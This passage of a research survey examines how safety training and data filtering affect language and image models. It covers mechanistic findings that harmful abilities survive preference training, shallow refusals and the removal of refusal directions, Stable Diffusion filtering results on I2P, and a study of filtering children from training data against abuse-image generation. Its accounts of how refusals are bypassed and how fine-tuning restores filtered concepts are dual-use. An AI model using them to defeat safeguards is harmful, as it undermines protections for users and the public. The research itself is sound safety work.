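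Grebe and colleagues report that the few methods adapted to these models either fail to remove harmful content reliably or erase too much. Their own method uses a frozen model to pull the edited model towards a safe alternative and push it away from the unwanted concept, concentrating on the most influential stages of generation. Compared with EraseFlow, the previous best method, it lowered the rate of unsafe images by 17 percentage points for nudity and 15 for bloody gore.

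The new method also reduced over-erasure, the loss of concepts the model was supposed to keep. In tests that erased particular celebrities, retention of the others rose in the best case from 16.67% with the older method to 74.67% with the new one, so about a quarter were still lost. Erasing "gore" might similarly affect pictures of surgery or red paint, which a developer would have to test separately.

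### What preference training leaves in the weights

If training removed harmful abilities, the weights that produce them should change or disappear. Jain, Kirk and colleagues looked for such changes in models simple enough to inspect (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, 2023). In one experiment, they built a model that counted how often one letter appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another. In the fine-tuning data, the two counts always differed by the same amount, so the model could answer correctly by keeping its old count and adding a constant.

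Fine-tuning in these experiments usually added a small transformation of this kind, which the researchers call a wrapper, and left the original ability in place. The researchers could often restore the ability by removing a few weights or neurons, or by training the model for a few more steps. Models trained on simple children's stories behaved similarly. Neither test involved a large chatbot with safety training.

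Lee and colleagues studied real toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small and old model. They trained a detector on the model's internal activity and used it to find neurons whose output made insults and obscenities more likely. After DPO, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights of those neurons hardly changed. Instead, many tiny changes in earlier layers shifted the model's activity so that it no longer triggered those neurons. When the researchers made just seven of the toxic neurons easier to trigger, the score rose to 0.458.

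This is strong evidence that the ability remained in GPT-2. The explanation of how DPO suppressed it has held up less well. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, 2024) tested GPT-2 and three newer models by giving the toxic neurons in each original model the activity they have after DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons of the same type. After training, about half of these neurons pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more.

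So a developer can't expect to find and delete a few neurons that contain the harmful behaviour. The newer study also found that the neurons' output weights were nearly identical before and after DPO, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. The study corrects the account of how the bypass works, but it gives no reason to think that training removed the model's ability to produce harmful output.

### How far into an answer a refusal reaches

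Some refusal training changes little beyond a model's opening words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to base models with no safety training. Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% and Gemma 7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. The base models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve much of its effect by making those opening words more likely.

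The trained models appeared to have taken a shortcut, changing mainly how they began their answers. Qi and colleagues compared each model's token predictions with its base model's over the course of harmful answers, and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. If an answer got past those tokens without a refusal, the model often continued it.

Ordinary training data encourage this. People who write example refusals don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then stop. Preference training based on the model's own answers has a similar gap, because once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the training to penalise. Qi and colleagues trained models on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals, which made the models harder to exploit.

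This weakness depends partly on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged form of preference training that suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of an unsafe answer, the average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. Nguyen and colleagues also found that adding written reasoning to the training examples changed how models computed refusals. But none of their three methods achieved all three of these results: spreading refusal over many components, preserving general abilities and allowing small, targeted corrections.

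A model may also detect harm deep into an answer but continue anyway. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports a clear internal signal of harm when the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn is inserted in the middle of a harmful answer. The signal grows stronger as the answer continues, and is much weaker in the ordinary words around the marker.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found a similar separation in OLMo-3, a model whose developer published checkpoints from throughout its training. The representations OLMo-3 uses for moral judgement formed during pretraining and rotated only modestly in later training. The internal direction that controls refusal was mostly new, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to its nearest precursor in the base model. Removing that direction cut the refusal rate in the test from 25% to zero and hardly affected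 moral judgement. A further test indicated that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow signal of harm and does not use most of the model's moral information. Refusal in Llama seemed to use broader moral information, so this may not apply to every model.

Later training can also suppress refusals. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) tracked an internal refusal signal in models that reason at length before answering. The signal dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer in poorly aligned models, but dropped little or not at all in models with better safety training. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reports that disabling neurons associated with reasoning made reasoning models safer again, whereas disabling random neurons did not. Reasoning training had apparently masked the earlier safety training without deleting it, much as safety training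 masks what a model learned before. Developers who train a model to refuse and then to reason should therefore repeat the safety tests afterwards.

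## What filtered image models still produce

OpenAI's two copies of GLIDE differed only in their training data, so any difference in their pictures should come from the filter. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and graphic content on request, but OpenAI published no rates, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was. The filter may also have made no difference on some prompts.

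GLIDE (filtered), a smaller model that OpenAI released to the public, shows how well filtering can work when a developer is willing to discard most of its training data. OpenAI tried to remove every picture of a person, along with violent objects and some hate symbols. This left about 67 million image-text pairs out of several hundred million, according to a copy of the model card hosted by Hugging Face. OpenAI's testers then tried adversarial prompts and never got a recognisable human being. This result did not require a perfect filter. OpenAI had checked the filter on about a thousand images and found no missed people, but a clean sample of that size is compatible with 200,000 or more pictures of people among the 67 million.

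The model card warns that GLIDE (filtered) is weak on anything involving people, and that it also combines objects in complex scenes less well than models of similar size trained on OpenAI's internal dataset. The hate-symbol filter covered only swastikas and Confederate flags, so the model may still produce other hate symbols. When the testers steered it with a separate CLIP model trained on unfiltered data, some recognisable facial expressions and hateful imagery came back.

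Few developers want an image generator that can't draw people. Stability AI tried to remove only the sexual images from its training data, and outsiders could measure the result because the company released the model's weights.

### The filter in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on LAION-2B-en, with the sexual images left in. For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI trained a new model from scratch on a different part of LAION-5B. Its *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes removing adult content with LAION's NSFW filter. Its *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the threshold as an "unsafe" score of 0.1, which the company calls conservative; LAION recommended 0.5.

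The company's founder, Emad Mostaque, argued that an open model could not safely contain both children and pornography, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Some users were unconvinced. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology*, reports accusations of censorship, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* attributes users' anger partly to the choice of training data.

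Other users had the more practical complaint that the new model was bad at depicting people, and Stability AI accepted this within weeks. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company explained that its new dataset had improved pictures of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people". Many of the images it removed were false positives. Stability AI made the filter less aggressive for version 2.1 and reported better anatomy and hands, with sample pictures but no measurements.

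"Less aggressive" understated the change. The threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.98, so the filter removed only images that LAION's classifier scored as almost certainly unsafe. If the scores were accurate probabilities, the old threshold would suit a developer who thinks keeping a sexual image is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, while the new threshold would suit one who thinks losing the harmless image is 49 times as bad as keeping the sexual one.

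Stability AI did not retrain the model from scratch with the new threshold, though. Microsoft's catalogue page, *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1*, describes version 2.1 as version 2.0 with 55,000 more training steps at the old threshold of 0.1 and then 155,000 at the looser 0.98. The looser filter therefore applied to about 8% of all training steps, including those for version 2.0. For the lower-resolution edition, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives 220,000 steps at 0.98, or about 14%. The training data section of Microsoft's page mentions only the 0.1 threshold, so the later change is easy to miss.

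### What the two versions did with the same prompts

Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) is a set of 4,703 prompts covering seven kinds of content. Schramowski and colleagues built it by searching Lexica, an archive of pictures and prompts from Stable Diffusion users, for 26 keywords such as "bullying" and "nudity", and taking the prompts behind up to 250 of the closest pictures for each keyword. They then generated ten pictures per prompt and ran two classifiers on them. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, but this test counted only genitalia. Q16 detects a much wider range of objectionable content. A picture counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it.

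The table gives the share of pictures flagged for each version, alone and with Safe Latent Diffusion at maximum strength. This method steers a picture away from unsafe concepts as it forms.

| Category of prompt | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.4 with guidance | 2.0 with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 35% | 29% | 6% | 5% |
| Violence | 43% | 44% | 14% | 14% |
| Shocking | 52% | 51% | 13% | 13% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 40% | 7% | 6% |
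| Hate | 40% | 44% | 9% | 15% |
| Harassment | 34% | 40% | 9% | 14% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 37% | 6% | 10% |
| Overall | 39% | 40% | 9% | 10% |

Filtering lowered the rate for sexual prompts by six percentage points but did not lower the overall rate. Stability AI had aimed the filter at pornography and left violence in the data, so the overall result does not count against it. The result for sexual prompts is disappointing, because even the weakest of the four guidance settings brought version 1.4 down to 23% on those prompts, lower than filtering achieved.

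The results of a second test were more favourable. Schramowski and colleagues prompted the models with the word "body" after each of 50 nationalities, as in "japanese body", and generated 100 pictures for each. None of the prompts mentioned nudity, but version 1.4 produced exposed genitalia in 36% of the pictures overall and in more than 75% of those for Japan. The pattern came from the training data. Of the 100 images in LAION-2B-en closest to "japanese body", about 90% were explicit, compared with an average of 22% across all 50 countries. The overall rate fell to 12% in version 2.0. Guidance lowered it to 9% on version 1.4 and to 6% on version 2.0.

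Filtering removed two-thirds of the nudity in the "body" test and a sixth of the flagged pictures on I2P. Differences in measurement probably explain much of the gap. The "body" test used only NudeNet, which detects what the filter was meant to remove. On I2P, a picture from a sexual prompt also counts if Q16 flags something else in it, such as blood, which a nudity filter can't prevent. The prompts also matter, because a model's response to "japanese body" depends on which pictures accompanied those words in its training data, and the filter removed most of the ones that led to nudity.

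The classifiers also raise false alarms. Schramowski and colleagues put the false-positive rate at roughly the rate that remains under maximum guidance, which is 6% for sexual prompts. If $o$ is the observed rate, $f$ the false-positive rate and the classifiers miss nothing, the true rate is

$$t=\frac{o-f}{1-f}$$

This correction gives about 31% for version 1.4 and 24% for version 2.0, a reduction of 21% instead of the 17% in the raw figures. It improves the result for guidance far more, because it treats every picture still flagged at the maximum setting as a false alarm. That is generous, since nobody had checked by hand that those pictures were harmless.

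Maximum guidance also changes pictures greatly, and Schramowski and colleagues accept that it probably conflicts with their aim of altering as little as possible. But the loss of quality on ordinary prompts seems small. Crowdworkers rated the guided picture as good as the original or better in about 64% of comparisons.

### A larger comparison

Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, ran I2P on 11 open models and evaluated more than 1.5 million pictures. They tested each model on its own, with a newer form of guidance called SEGA, and with a negative prompt, a description of what to avoid that takes the place of the empty prompt in ordinary guidance. These are some of the rates for sexual prompts:

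| Model | Alone | With SEGA | With a negative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29% | 5% | 9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 23% | 4% | 6% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 22% | 3% | 5% |
| MultiFusion | 22% | 1% | 2% |
| Paella | 41% | 15% | 25% |

The rate again drops six points from version 1.4 to 2.0. But version 1.4 scored 35% in the earlier study and 29% in the later one, with the same prompts and the same pair of classifiers. Version 2.0 also scored 29% in the earlier study, so comparing that figure with version 1.4's in the later study would suggest that filtering had no effect. These rates are useful only for comparing models within the same study.

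Version 2.1 did no worse than version 2.0 despite its much looser filter. The one-point difference is too small to interpret, but there is no sign that loosening the filter brought the sexual material back. Perhaps the 8% of training done with the looser filter was too little to do so. A model trained at 0.98 from the start might not score as low.

Some prompts are also much worse than the average. Brack and colleagues estimated that the worst of 25 sexual prompts would yield flagged pictures 87% of the time with version 1.4 and 86% of the time with versions 2.0 and 2.1. With SEGA, the figures were 39%, 34% and 30%, respectively. Filtering made such pictures less common overall, but a user who tried 25 sexual prompts could still expect to find one that usually produced them.

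### Counting exposed bodies

Many papers on concept erasure instead report how many exposed body parts NudeNet finds when a model generates one picture for each I2P prompt. Heng and Soh (2023) reported this count in *Selective Amnesia* for version 1.4, version 2.1, and version 1.4 with each of three methods for suppressing nudity. Their own method trains the model to draw clothed people when a prompt asks for naked ones. The other two were Safe Latent Diffusion at medium strength and ESD-u, the erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues.

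They also made 1,000 pictures per model with the prompt "a photo of a naked person". The last column gives the number of exposed female breasts and genitalia in those pictures, which can exceed 1,000 because one picture may contain several.

| Model | I2P, all exposed parts | I2P, without armpits, bellies and feet | "A photo of a naked person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 809 | 385 | 1,842 |
| 2.1 (filtered) | 555 | 210 | 886 |
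| 1.4 with Selective Amnesia | 292 | 118 | 272 |
| 1.4 with medium guidance | 204 | 71 | 466 |
| 1.4 with ESD-u | 133 | 47 | 60 |

By the usual count of all detections, filtering removed 31% and erasure with ESD-u removed 84%. But more than half of the detections for versions 1.4 and 2.1 were armpits, bellies and feet, which a pornography filter isn't meant to remove. Without them, filtering's reduction rises to 45% and ESD-u's to 88%. Erasure still removes far more, but its lead shrinks from 53 to 43 percentage points.

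The last column is the strongest evidence against the filter. When the prompt explicitly requested a naked person, NudeNet found 201 instances of exposed female genitalia in 1,000 pictures from version 2.1. That is less than half the 453 found for version 1.4, but it shows that the filter did not remove the model's ability to depict naked bodies.

These counts depend heavily on how researchers set up the detector. Heng and Soh used a detection threshold of 0.6 and checked some of the results by hand. Of 16 pictures from their own model that NudeNet flagged for female genitalia, only 10 showed any. The detector also often mistook male chests for female breasts. With a stricter threshold of 0.75 and six body parts, *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports 209 detections for version 1.4 on the full set of prompts. Heng and Soh's figures for the same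 six parts add up to 385. However, the 2026 paper reports 49 detections of male genitalia, compared with Heng and Soh's 6, and a stricter threshold can only lower a count. The two teams must therefore have differed in something besides the threshold, perhaps the version of the detector or the way they generated the pictures.

The set of prompts also varies between papers. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes using only the 142 I2P prompts related to nudity, about 3% of the total. Two papers' results for "nudity on I2P" may not be comparable if they used different prompts, body parts or thresholds.

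A low count can also mean that the model has stopped drawing people. Heng and Soh found that ESD often produced pictures unrelated to the prompt. When they used a variant of it to erase Brad Pitt, 35% of the pictures for prompts naming him contained no face, compared with 10% from the original model. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore reports separately how often no recognisable person remains. Filtering may lower the count in a similar way. Version 2.0 learned from far fewer pictures of people, and it may produce less nudity partly because it is less able to draw bodies at all.

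### Whether suppression beats filtering

Version 2.1 is a poor example of filtering, because the data for its final training stage included images that LAION's recommended threshold would have excluded. These figures therefore don't establish that suppression works better than filtering. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) comes close to that conclusion when it notes that version 2.1 still produces nudity on I2P and infers that "simple dataset filtering is insufficient" to erase the concept completely. This is correct about version 2.1, but it doesn't hold for filtering in general. The developer of GLIDE (filtered) filtered out a whole category as thoroughly as it could, and the category disappeared from the model's pictures.

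The comparison between versions 1.4 and 2.0 has a different weakness, because Stability AI changed much more than the filter. Version 2.0 replaced OpenAI's CLIP text encoder with OpenCLIP and used a different selection of images for visual appeal. Users found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a popular way to imitate that fantasy artist, no longer worked. They suspected that the company had removed his pictures, but Mostaque replied that nobody had filtered out any artists. According to The Decoder, the training data for OpenAI's encoder included many artists and celebrities, while the new encoder's did not. If a new encoder can make an artist's style disappear, it can also change how a model responds to sexual prompts.

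MultiFusion uses the same image-generating component as version 1.4 but a more capable text encoder. In Brack and colleagues' test, its rate on sexual prompts was 22%, the same as for the filtered version 2.1. So a change of encoder could in principle account for the whole improvement that people attribute to the filter.

A general change in how the model reads prompts probably doesn't explain version 2.0's lower rate on sexual prompts. Such a change might be expected to lower the rate across categories, as happened with MultiFusion, whose rate fell by seven points both on sexual prompts and overall. Version 2.0's rate fell by six points on sexual prompts but only two overall, and no other category in Schramowski and colleagues' test fell by more than a point. The fall was almost entirely in the category that the filter targeted, which is good evidence that the filter caused it. Other factors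 also matter a lot, however. Paella also learned from LAION-5B, but it scored 12 points higher than version 1.4.

The way I2P was compiled may make version 2.0 look slightly safer than it is. The prompts were chosen because an earlier Stable Diffusion model had turned them into pictures resembling "nudity" or "violence", and another model would probably do so a little less often even without a filter. On the other hand, Stability AI did not filter the new encoder's training data, so version 2.0 could still recognise sexual language and needed only some matching content in its training images to depict it.

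Real users wrote the I2P prompts, usually without trying to get past any safeguard, and none of the prompts was designed to attack the model under test. I2P therefore mostly measures how often a model produces such pictures for someone who isn't working hard to get them. Researchers now use tougher tests for suppression. *Empty SPACE* uses prompts from MMA-Diffusion, which include both explicit requests and disguised ones, and *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* adds three more sets. But the second paper's main nudity test still starts from the unfiltered version 1.4, so it only compares ways of suppressing a concept the model has learned. A fair comparison of filtering and suppression would have the same attacker target a strictly filtered model and an otherwise identical suppressed one.

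Version 1.4 produces 6% only when users run it with guidance. Without guidance the rate returns to 35%, while version 2.0 scores 29% without relying on users to keep guidance on. For an open-weight release, even a mediocre filter therefore does better than guidance against a determined user. Erasure is a stronger alternative to filtering because it changes the weights, and it beat the filter by a wide margin on the body counts. A company that runs the model on its own servers keeps guidance on, so the relevant comparison there is between the filter's 29% and guidance's 6%.

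### The case for keeping harmful images

Brack and colleagues argue from their results that a model exposed to harmful images during training is better able to tell them from acceptable ones, and that a developer can then instruct it in words to avoid them. They consider this more promising than relying on filtering alone.

Guidance also has a practical advantage over filtering that doesn't depend on any benchmark. Standards of what is inappropriate differ between cultures and change over time, and a children's service needs stricter rules than a tool for adult artists. A developer using guidance can change the rules by rewriting a sentence, while one using filtering has to write a new specification, filter the data again and retrain the model from scratch.

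The claim that seeing more sexual images makes a model better at avoiding them is weaker. If it were true, guidance should work best on the unfiltered version 1.4, but SEGA left 5% of pictures flagged for version 1.4, 4% for version 2.0 and 3% for version 2.1, and negative prompts showed the same order. The relative reductions were about the same for all three versions, at 83% to 86%. As with Safe Latent Diffusion, filtering did not make suppression less effective.

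One way to defend the argument is to say that the filter in version 2.0 left enough sexual material for guidance to work with, so the test doesn't show what complete removal would do. That is fair, although a model with no sexual images in its training data would also need guidance much less. The other is to say that understanding language matters more than seeing pictures. MultiFusion, which has a stronger encoder, had the lowest rate of all 11 models under guidance (1%), and Brack and colleagues credit the encoder. But this is a reason to keep harmful material in the encoder's training data, not necessarily in the image generator's. A developer could train the encoder on everything, so that it can recognize what to avoid, and still filter the generator's training images.

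Brack and colleagues acknowledge that prompts from Stable Diffusion users may not represent how people use other products, and that the classifiers were not designed for AI-generated pictures, whose style or quality might affect the scores. They also want better-balanced datasets, because careless collection linked Japanese women with pornography. Guidance reduced that link without removing it. In Schramowski and colleagues' test, the countries whose images had the most nudity before guidance still tended to have the most afterwards (a correlation of 0.52).

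### Later models

The effect of filtering training data is harder to isolate in newer image generators. OpenAI relaxed its broad data filters for DALL·E 3, much as Stability AI did for Stable Diffusion 2.1, but it also checks prompts and finished pictures, so a user whose request is blocked cannot tell whether the model had learned to draw the picture.

Outsiders can still test what open-weight models produce. When Grebe and colleagues erased nudity and gore from current open models, their method left fewer unsafe pictures than the previous best one, so the models must have learned to produce both. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* includes examples of erasing hateful content from Stable Diffusion 3, which suggests that this model had also learned to produce it. But both papers test erasure methods rather than filters. To tell how a filter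 affected such a model's output, an outsider would need the filter's threshold, the categories it covered and a copy of the model trained without it, which OpenAI had for GLIDE.

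## Removing one concept when a model can combine others

An image generator can draw things that appear in none of its training images. A model that has learned from pictures of giraffes and pictures of bicycles can often draw a giraffe on a bicycle, because all the words in the prompt guide the denoiser at once. This ability, which researchers call composition, is much of what makes image generators useful, but it also makes it harder for a developer to prevent one kind of picture by deleting examples of it from the training data.

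This problem is most serious with child sexual abuse material. US law defines it as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18, and a model can combine what it has learned about each of those two elements, as Thiel acknowledged in his audit of LAION-5B. Removing the illegal images from a dataset therefore doesn't ensure that a model trained on the rest can't produce new ones.

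### Choosing which part to remove

To prevent the combination, a developer has to remove at least one of its parts. Removing either part also removes the illegal images, since they contain both.

The most drastic choice is to remove all images of people from the training data, as OpenAI did for GLIDE (filtered), which could not depict anyone. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) take this as a sign that removing people is enough to stop someone who can only write prompts, but they ask whether a developer could remove less and keep a more useful model.

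Meyer reports that Stability AI removed sexual content from the data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 because Mostaque thought it too dangerous to allow both pictures of children and pornography. The reasoning is sound, but the filtering works only if the model can no longer produce one of the two, and versions 2.0 and 2.1 both still produced nudity.

Creţu and colleagues tested the other option, keeping sexual content and removing images of children. They chose it partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit", which people disagree about. The law sets an age limit, although a photograph doesn't always reveal someone's age. Their definition includes drawings of children and pictures that show only part of a child, because a model can learn from those too.

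### What companies have promised

In April 2024, ten companies agreed to child-safety principles drawn up with Thorn, a non-profit that works to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human, an organisation concerned with technology's effects on society. The ten were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Invoke joined in July. According to the text published by Thorn (2024), they committed to detecting abuse material in their training data, removing it and reporting confirmed cases to the authorities.

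The principles also cover composition, asking companies to "address the risk" of having children alongside adult sexual content in the training data for image, video and audio generators. Creţu and colleagues describe the underlying recommendation as filtering children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, but the commitment doesn't require companies to remove anything in particular. A company could argue that it had addressed the risk by filtering out pornography or by checking generated images. Meta (2024) added that it would apply the principles "as appropriate".

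Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review published eighteen months later, reports that several leading companies had filtered abuse material out of training datasets. It concludes that this isn't enough, because a model can still combine other concepts to produce such material, and that more companies need a way to deal with this problem. It also warns that general filters for adult content can miss abuse material, so developers need specialised tools and expert reviewers. The review relies partly on company information that Thorn did not verify, so it is better evidence of the work that remains than of the companies' success so far.

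### How many images a filter misses

Creţu and colleagues first looked for the best way to find pictures of children automatically. They tested more than 20 methods, including programs that estimate age from faces, models that answer questions about a picture, and searches of the captions. They used hand-labelled samples from CC3M, a collection of web images with carefully cleaned captions, and LAION-Face, the LAION-400M images in which a detector found a human face. The table gives the share of pictures of children that the best method of each kind found.

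| Dataset | Caption only | Image only | Both | Other pictures wrongly flagged, using both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 58.8% | 87.9% | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| LAION-Face | 67.5% | 86.1% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

Although much less reliable than the images, captions identified some children whom the image programs missed. No method found every child. The LAION-Face figures are less precise than they look, because that sample contained only 237 pictures of children.

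A recall of 94% would be excellent for many purposes. In a hypothetical collection with 10 million images of children, it leaves

$$10{,}000{,}000\times(1-0.94)=600{,}000$$

images for the model to learn from. LAION-2B-en is larger still. If 7% of its 2.32 billion images show children, as in CC3M, there are about 160 million of them, and nearly 10 million would get past the filter. Creţu and colleagues mention a concurrent study that reported 99% detection, but it did not count drawings and tested only pictures whose captions contained words related to children. Even 99% would leave 100,000 of the hypothetical 10 million.

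The filter also removed many pictures without children. It discarded 27.2% of CC3M, and the researchers' estimates imply that only about a quarter of those images showed a child.

Cost is less of an obstacle than the paper suggests. It estimates that labelling LAION-2B-en one image at a time would take 10 to 476 years, depending on the method. But the team labelled the 34.3 million images of LAION-Face in nine days, using the faster method on eight processors. At that rate, 800 processors could label LAION-2B-en in about six days, which a large company could afford. However, no automatic method available at the time of the study caught nearly all the images it was meant to find.

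### What the filtered models could still depict

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on both datasets, with and without the filter. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same design, starting weights, training settings and order of data. This isolates the filter's effect much better than comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0, where the text encoder also changed.

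Testing the models for abuse images would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers used a harmless substitute, a child wearing glasses. They had filtered out the concept "child" and left in "wearing glasses". Human raters judged whether each picture showed the combination.

The researchers measured protection by the number of pictures a user must generate before one is likely to succeed. If each picture succeeds with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ pictures is

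$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With the filtered models, this chance reached 95% after at most 12 pictures, which means at least a fifth of the pictures succeeded. If one picture in 100,000 succeeded, a user would need about 300,000 pictures to reach 95%, and a company that monitors its service would have many opportunities to notice. The filter made the combination harder to produce, but a user would still need far fewer pictures than that.

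The filter also made the people in the successful pictures look older. Raters judged them to be about 15 on average, compared with 7 or 8 for the unfiltered models. The filter had therefore weakened what the models learned about young children more than the number of attempts suggests. Creţu and colleagues recognise that a filter could be worth having if it made a model less useful to offenders, even if it could not prevent every such picture.

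The filtered LAION-Face model needed at most 9 attempts, compared with at most 12 for the filtered CC3M model. The researchers take this as confirmation that filtering works less well on larger datasets, but the weaker filter used on LAION-Face could also explain the result. The most accurate method needed too many resources to run on all of LAION-Face, so the team used one that caught 87.3% of the children there, while the CC3M filter caught 93.9%. They estimate that children remained in about 2% of the filtered LAION-Face images and 0.6% of the filtered CC3M images.

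Fine-tuning the filtered models removed most of the remaining protection. To test whether a perfect filter would have protected better, the researchers used a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model was trained. No prompt they tried produced the character, but after fine-tuning, the model could draw it, including with glasses on. They conclude that filtering children out of the training data gives limited protection to a closed-weight model and none to an open-weight one.

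The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The failure with closed weights came from a filter that missed 6% to 13% of the children. Prompting alone did not produce the cartoon character, which was completely absent from the training data, or people in GLIDE (filtered), who were very nearly absent. A more accurate filter might therefore protect a closed model much better, although children resemble adults more than a new cartoon character resembles anything, so a model might still fill in some of what is missing. Nobody knows how few images of children would have to remain for filtering to work. The study also did not test filtering together with the checks on prompts and finished pictures that a closed service would use.

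The experiment also used only models that were small by commercial standards and shared the design of the first Stable Diffusion models. Creţu and colleagues expect filtering to do even worse with larger models, because these learn from more of the missed images and combine concepts better, but they lacked the computing power to test this. Glasses are also a small accessory that appears on many faces. Real abuse material is more complex, so the number of attempts in this test doesn't apply to it.

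### Playgrounds, women and mothers

Filtering out images of children also removes whatever else is in those images. The researchers prompted each model 50 times for a playground, a woman and a mother. Filtering made playgrounds harder to generate with LAION-Face but not with CC3M. This is probably because every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playground images are mostly children's, so the filter deleted most of the playgrounds. More than half of CC3M's images show no people, which probably left enough empty playgrounds to learn from.

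Filtering did not make women harder to generate, and in some cases it made mothers easier to generate, perhaps because the remaining pictures of mothers were simpler. But with both datasets, raters judged the mothers to be older after filtering, and the filtered LAION-Face model generated women and mothers more often in the style of a painting than a photograph.

The team also tried filters that removed fewer pictures by mistake. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more like paintings. On CC3M, however, such a filter produced new problems, with fewer recognisable playgrounds and more stylised mothers. With only 50 pictures per prompt and mixed results, chance may explain some of the individual changes. The playground result is easier to trust because it has a plausible cause in the data. A standard measure of image quality changed significantly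 in only two cases, so it missed nearly all of these effects.

### What testers may lawfully do

Creţu and colleagues could not check whether glasses were a good substitute, because generating the real material is a crime where they work. Companies have the same difficulty. Under the principles they agreed with Thorn, they should test whether models can produce abuse material, but only "within the bounds of law".

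In the United States, those limits are strict. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, published in September 2025, quotes Pfefferkorn as saying that companies risk prosecution for testing models they want to improve, while offenders face no such restraint. Arkansas and some other states have made exceptions for testing, but these do not protect against stricter federal law. Pfefferkorn wanted Congress to pass a narrow exemption.

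In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers examine whether models can generate child abuse images. The government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. In the House of Lords' *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), a minister said that anyone testing for such risks faced "significant legal jeopardy". The proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. According to a memorandum on the UK Parliament website, the practical reason for the change was that developers could not tell when their safeguards had failed or whether a repair had worked.

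The change became law in 2026. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act lets a minister permit particular organisations to possess image generators made for abuse material, for purposes such as testing what they can do. The Act also makes it an offence to make or possess such generators, though this offence did not take effect when the Act passed. A developer in Britain therefore needs official permission before testing a model in this way, and researchers in other countries, including those who carried out the glasses study, remain subject to their own laws.

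## Whether a model trained on clean data can recognise harm

If a language model learns to recognise abuse mainly by reading it, filtering its training data so that it writes less abuse may also make it worse at spotting abuse. This would matter both to a chatbot's developer and to a website that wants to use the same model to moderate comments.

### Producing and identifying toxic text

Researchers test production by giving a model the beginning of a text and scoring how toxic its continuation is. They test identification by checking whether the model can tell that a finished text by somebody else is toxic.

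A trained model can lose much of its ability to write harmful answers and still recognise harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) looked for the weights that most helped a model write harmful answers and set them to zero, sparing any that mattered for ordinary tasks. They needed to remove at most about 0.001% of the weights, or some 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. The altered models gave far fewer harmful answers, even when the researchers had also disabled their refusals, but could still recognise harmful requests and explain the risks.

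Suppressing harmful output may even make a model better at recognising harm. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) reports that a small Llama model, after fine-tuning to write less toxic text, was better at classifying tweets that implied hatred without stating it. Both experiments used models that had finished pretraining, so they provide little evidence about a model that never read much abuse.

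### The trade-off in filtered models

The idea that filtering makes a model less toxic but worse at recognising toxicity comes largely from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on C4 several times, each time with a different filter. It scored every document for toxicity with Perspective API and removed those above a threshold. It also tried an inverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents (those scoring below 0.06).

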